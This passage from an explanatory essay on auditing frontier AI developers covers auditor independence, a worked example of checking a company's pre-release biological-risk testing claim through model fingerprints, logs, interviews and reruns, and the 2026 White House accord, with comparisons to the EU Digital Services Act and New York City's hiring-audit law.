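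To keep auditors independent, the proposal would require them to disclose their financial relationships with developers. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a friendly auditor, and people would have to observe a cooling-off period before moving between audit firms and developers. A developer could correct factual errors in an auditor's draft but not influence its conclusions. The proposal also calls for an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

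Audits go out of date quickly, because a company may change its model or filter within days. Under the proposal, each finding would list the conditions it depends on and lapse when they no longer hold. Major releases and serious incidents would trigger new reviews. This is a sensible way to handle documents that change after someone has scored them, but the developer and auditor would have to work together almost permanently, which makes the auditor's independence harder to maintain.

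Several of the proposal's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain from a larger market for audits. The paper nevertheless proposes funding for checks on audit quality, and some of its recommendations would make auditors' work harder.

### Checking one promise

The invented developer from earlier shows what an auditor could add. The developer promised to test each model for its ability to help make biological weapons before staff used the model extensively. It reports that it tested one model before release and that the model scored 64%. An auditor could check whether the report is true and whether the test also took place before staff used the model extensively, as promised.

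She begins by asking for the framework as it stood in March and for a digital fingerprint of the model on sale. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the file of model weights, and it changes if anyone alters the file. If the tested file has the same fingerprint, the company tested the model it released. A different fingerprint would mean training continued after the test, and she would have to ask how much the model had improved.

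The auditor next checks the dated logs, in which the computers that ran the test recorded when each job started, which file it loaded and whether it finished. She asks for every job that used the biological test, so that she can see any runs the company left out of its report. She gets the logs from the team that manages the computers, because the people who ran the test may have been able to edit their own notes, and compares them with the bills from the company's cloud supplier. The logs show one complete run on 20 March, but the access records show that staff throughout the company had been using the model since 3 March.

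She then separately interviews the researcher who ran the test, the engineer who gave staff access and a member of the safety committee. She asks each to describe the order of events before showing them any documents. The engineer might say he thought the test was finished, which would suggest a misunderstanding. The researcher might mention an earlier attempt on a laptop that the central logs don't contain. Interviews are weak evidence of dates but useful for finding out which records are missing.

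Finally, she reruns part of the test. The company recorded correct answers to 320 of the 500 questions. She draws 100 questions at random and puts them to the stored model under the original settings. If the company's score is right, the model should answer between 55 and 73 of them correctly. This range is too wide to show whether the model was above the 60% threshold. She would need to rerun most of the test to establish that.

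She can learn more by comparing the answers question by question. If someone had invented the record, placing 64% of correct answers at random, it would match her rerun on only about

$$0.64^2 + 0.36^2 \approx 54\%$$

of the questions. A genuine record should match on nearly all of them, apart from a few on which the model's answers vary from run to run. A hundred questions are easily enough to tell these cases apart, though a careful forger who knew which questions were hard would do better than 54%.

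The auditor can now report that the company tested the released model before release, as it said, but 17 days after staff throughout the company began using it. Whether this broke the promise still depends on the meaning of "extensive". She also had to assume that the company gave her complete logs. The cloud bills and interviews make it harder to hide a run, but they can't rule out a hidden one, which is why Brundage and colleagues reserve that degree of confidence for a level that doesn't yet exist.

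A rerun also repeats any weakness in the original test. The auditor therefore needs permission to design some tests of her own, which she would have under the proposal.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the six American companies agreed to hire auditors. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the accord is broader than its title suggests.

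*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the accord calls for. A company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. An internal team should check that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

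The accord is voluntary and adds no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as formalising self-regulation. It mentions that laws might follow. Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

It also had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists what they agreed. (The December list names SpaceX where the September reports named xAI. Elon Musk leads both.)

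| By | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check whether it is keeping to the accord |

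An outsider will be able to check some of this in January, for example by asking each company to name its auditor. But a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Oddly, the companies also have to hire their auditors a month before they need to have any minimum standards for the auditors to check. These standards are "internal", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, so two companies could adopt quite different ones and both pass.

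As Desai (2026) notes in *Schellman CEO*, the accord also doesn't define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or limit the assessment to risks it already manages well. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of business relationships and a separate check on each auditor's quality. She runs a company that sells AI assessments and would benefit from rules that favour established firms, but her examples are convincing regardless of who gives them. Her point about scope matters most to outsiders, who may read a favourable report on a few controls as approval of the whole company.

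The signatories have promised to meet regularly to develop standards, so they may fill some of these gaps. They would then be writing the rules for their own auditors. California's new register of AI auditors could provide an outside standard, but the state has until 2029 to set it up.

### When the audited company pays

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires some companies to hire and pay their own auditors. Under Article 37, very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must undergo an independent audit every year. The auditor examines whether the company meets its duties under the Act, such as assessing and reducing the risks its service creates. The table compares these audits with the ones the accord promises.

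| | Digital Services Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays the auditor | The platform | The developer |
| What independence means | No related consulting work in the year before or after the audit, no more than ten years with one client, no fee that depends on the result | Not defined |
| How often | At least once a year | No date for finishing the first audit |
| What the auditor checks | Duties in the Act | The developer's own controls |
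| Who sees the result | The regulator, and the public in a version that may leave out confidential details | The board committee |
| After a bad result | The platform has a month to adopt the recommendations or justify refusing them | The board committee should see that the company fixes the problem |

The Act answers two of Desai's three questions, on independence and on conflicts of interest, and partly answers the third by requiring proven expertise. These rules could be copied into the accord or an American law with few changes. The ban on fees that depend on the result removes the most direct incentive to approve a client, but a subtler one remains because clients may not rehire an auditor known to be strict.

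Under New York City's hiring law, employers also choose and pay their auditors, and the potential violations that state officials found included doubts about the auditors' independence. The city's superficial checks were partly to blame. A careful auditor has no commercial advantage over a careless one if the regulator never rereads their audits.

The pressure on auditors could be stronger in frontier AI because it has so few clients. An audit firm whose only clients were three of the accord's six signatories, each paying the same fee, would lose a third of its revenue if it offended and lost one of them. A firm that audits hundreds of employers can more easily afford to lose one.

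Even so, the arrangement spares taxpayers the cost and can start quickly, and companies already share secrets with financial auditors and security testers whom they pay. But Brundage and colleagues, who support private audits, say that alternatives to it need urgent study. One possibility is a levy that each developer would pay as a fixed fee to a public body, which would choose the auditor, set the scope and receive the full report at the same time as the company. The developer would still bear the cost but could no longer replace an auditor whose findings it disliked. The public body would need enough expertise to choose well, and it would have to compete with developers for the few people who have it.

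As a cheaper safeguard, the regulator could repeat a small random share of the audits itself, as the New York State auditors did with the city's reviews. The original auditors wouldn't know in advance which audits the regulator would repeat. Comparing the two sets of findings would also help estimate the original auditors' recall.
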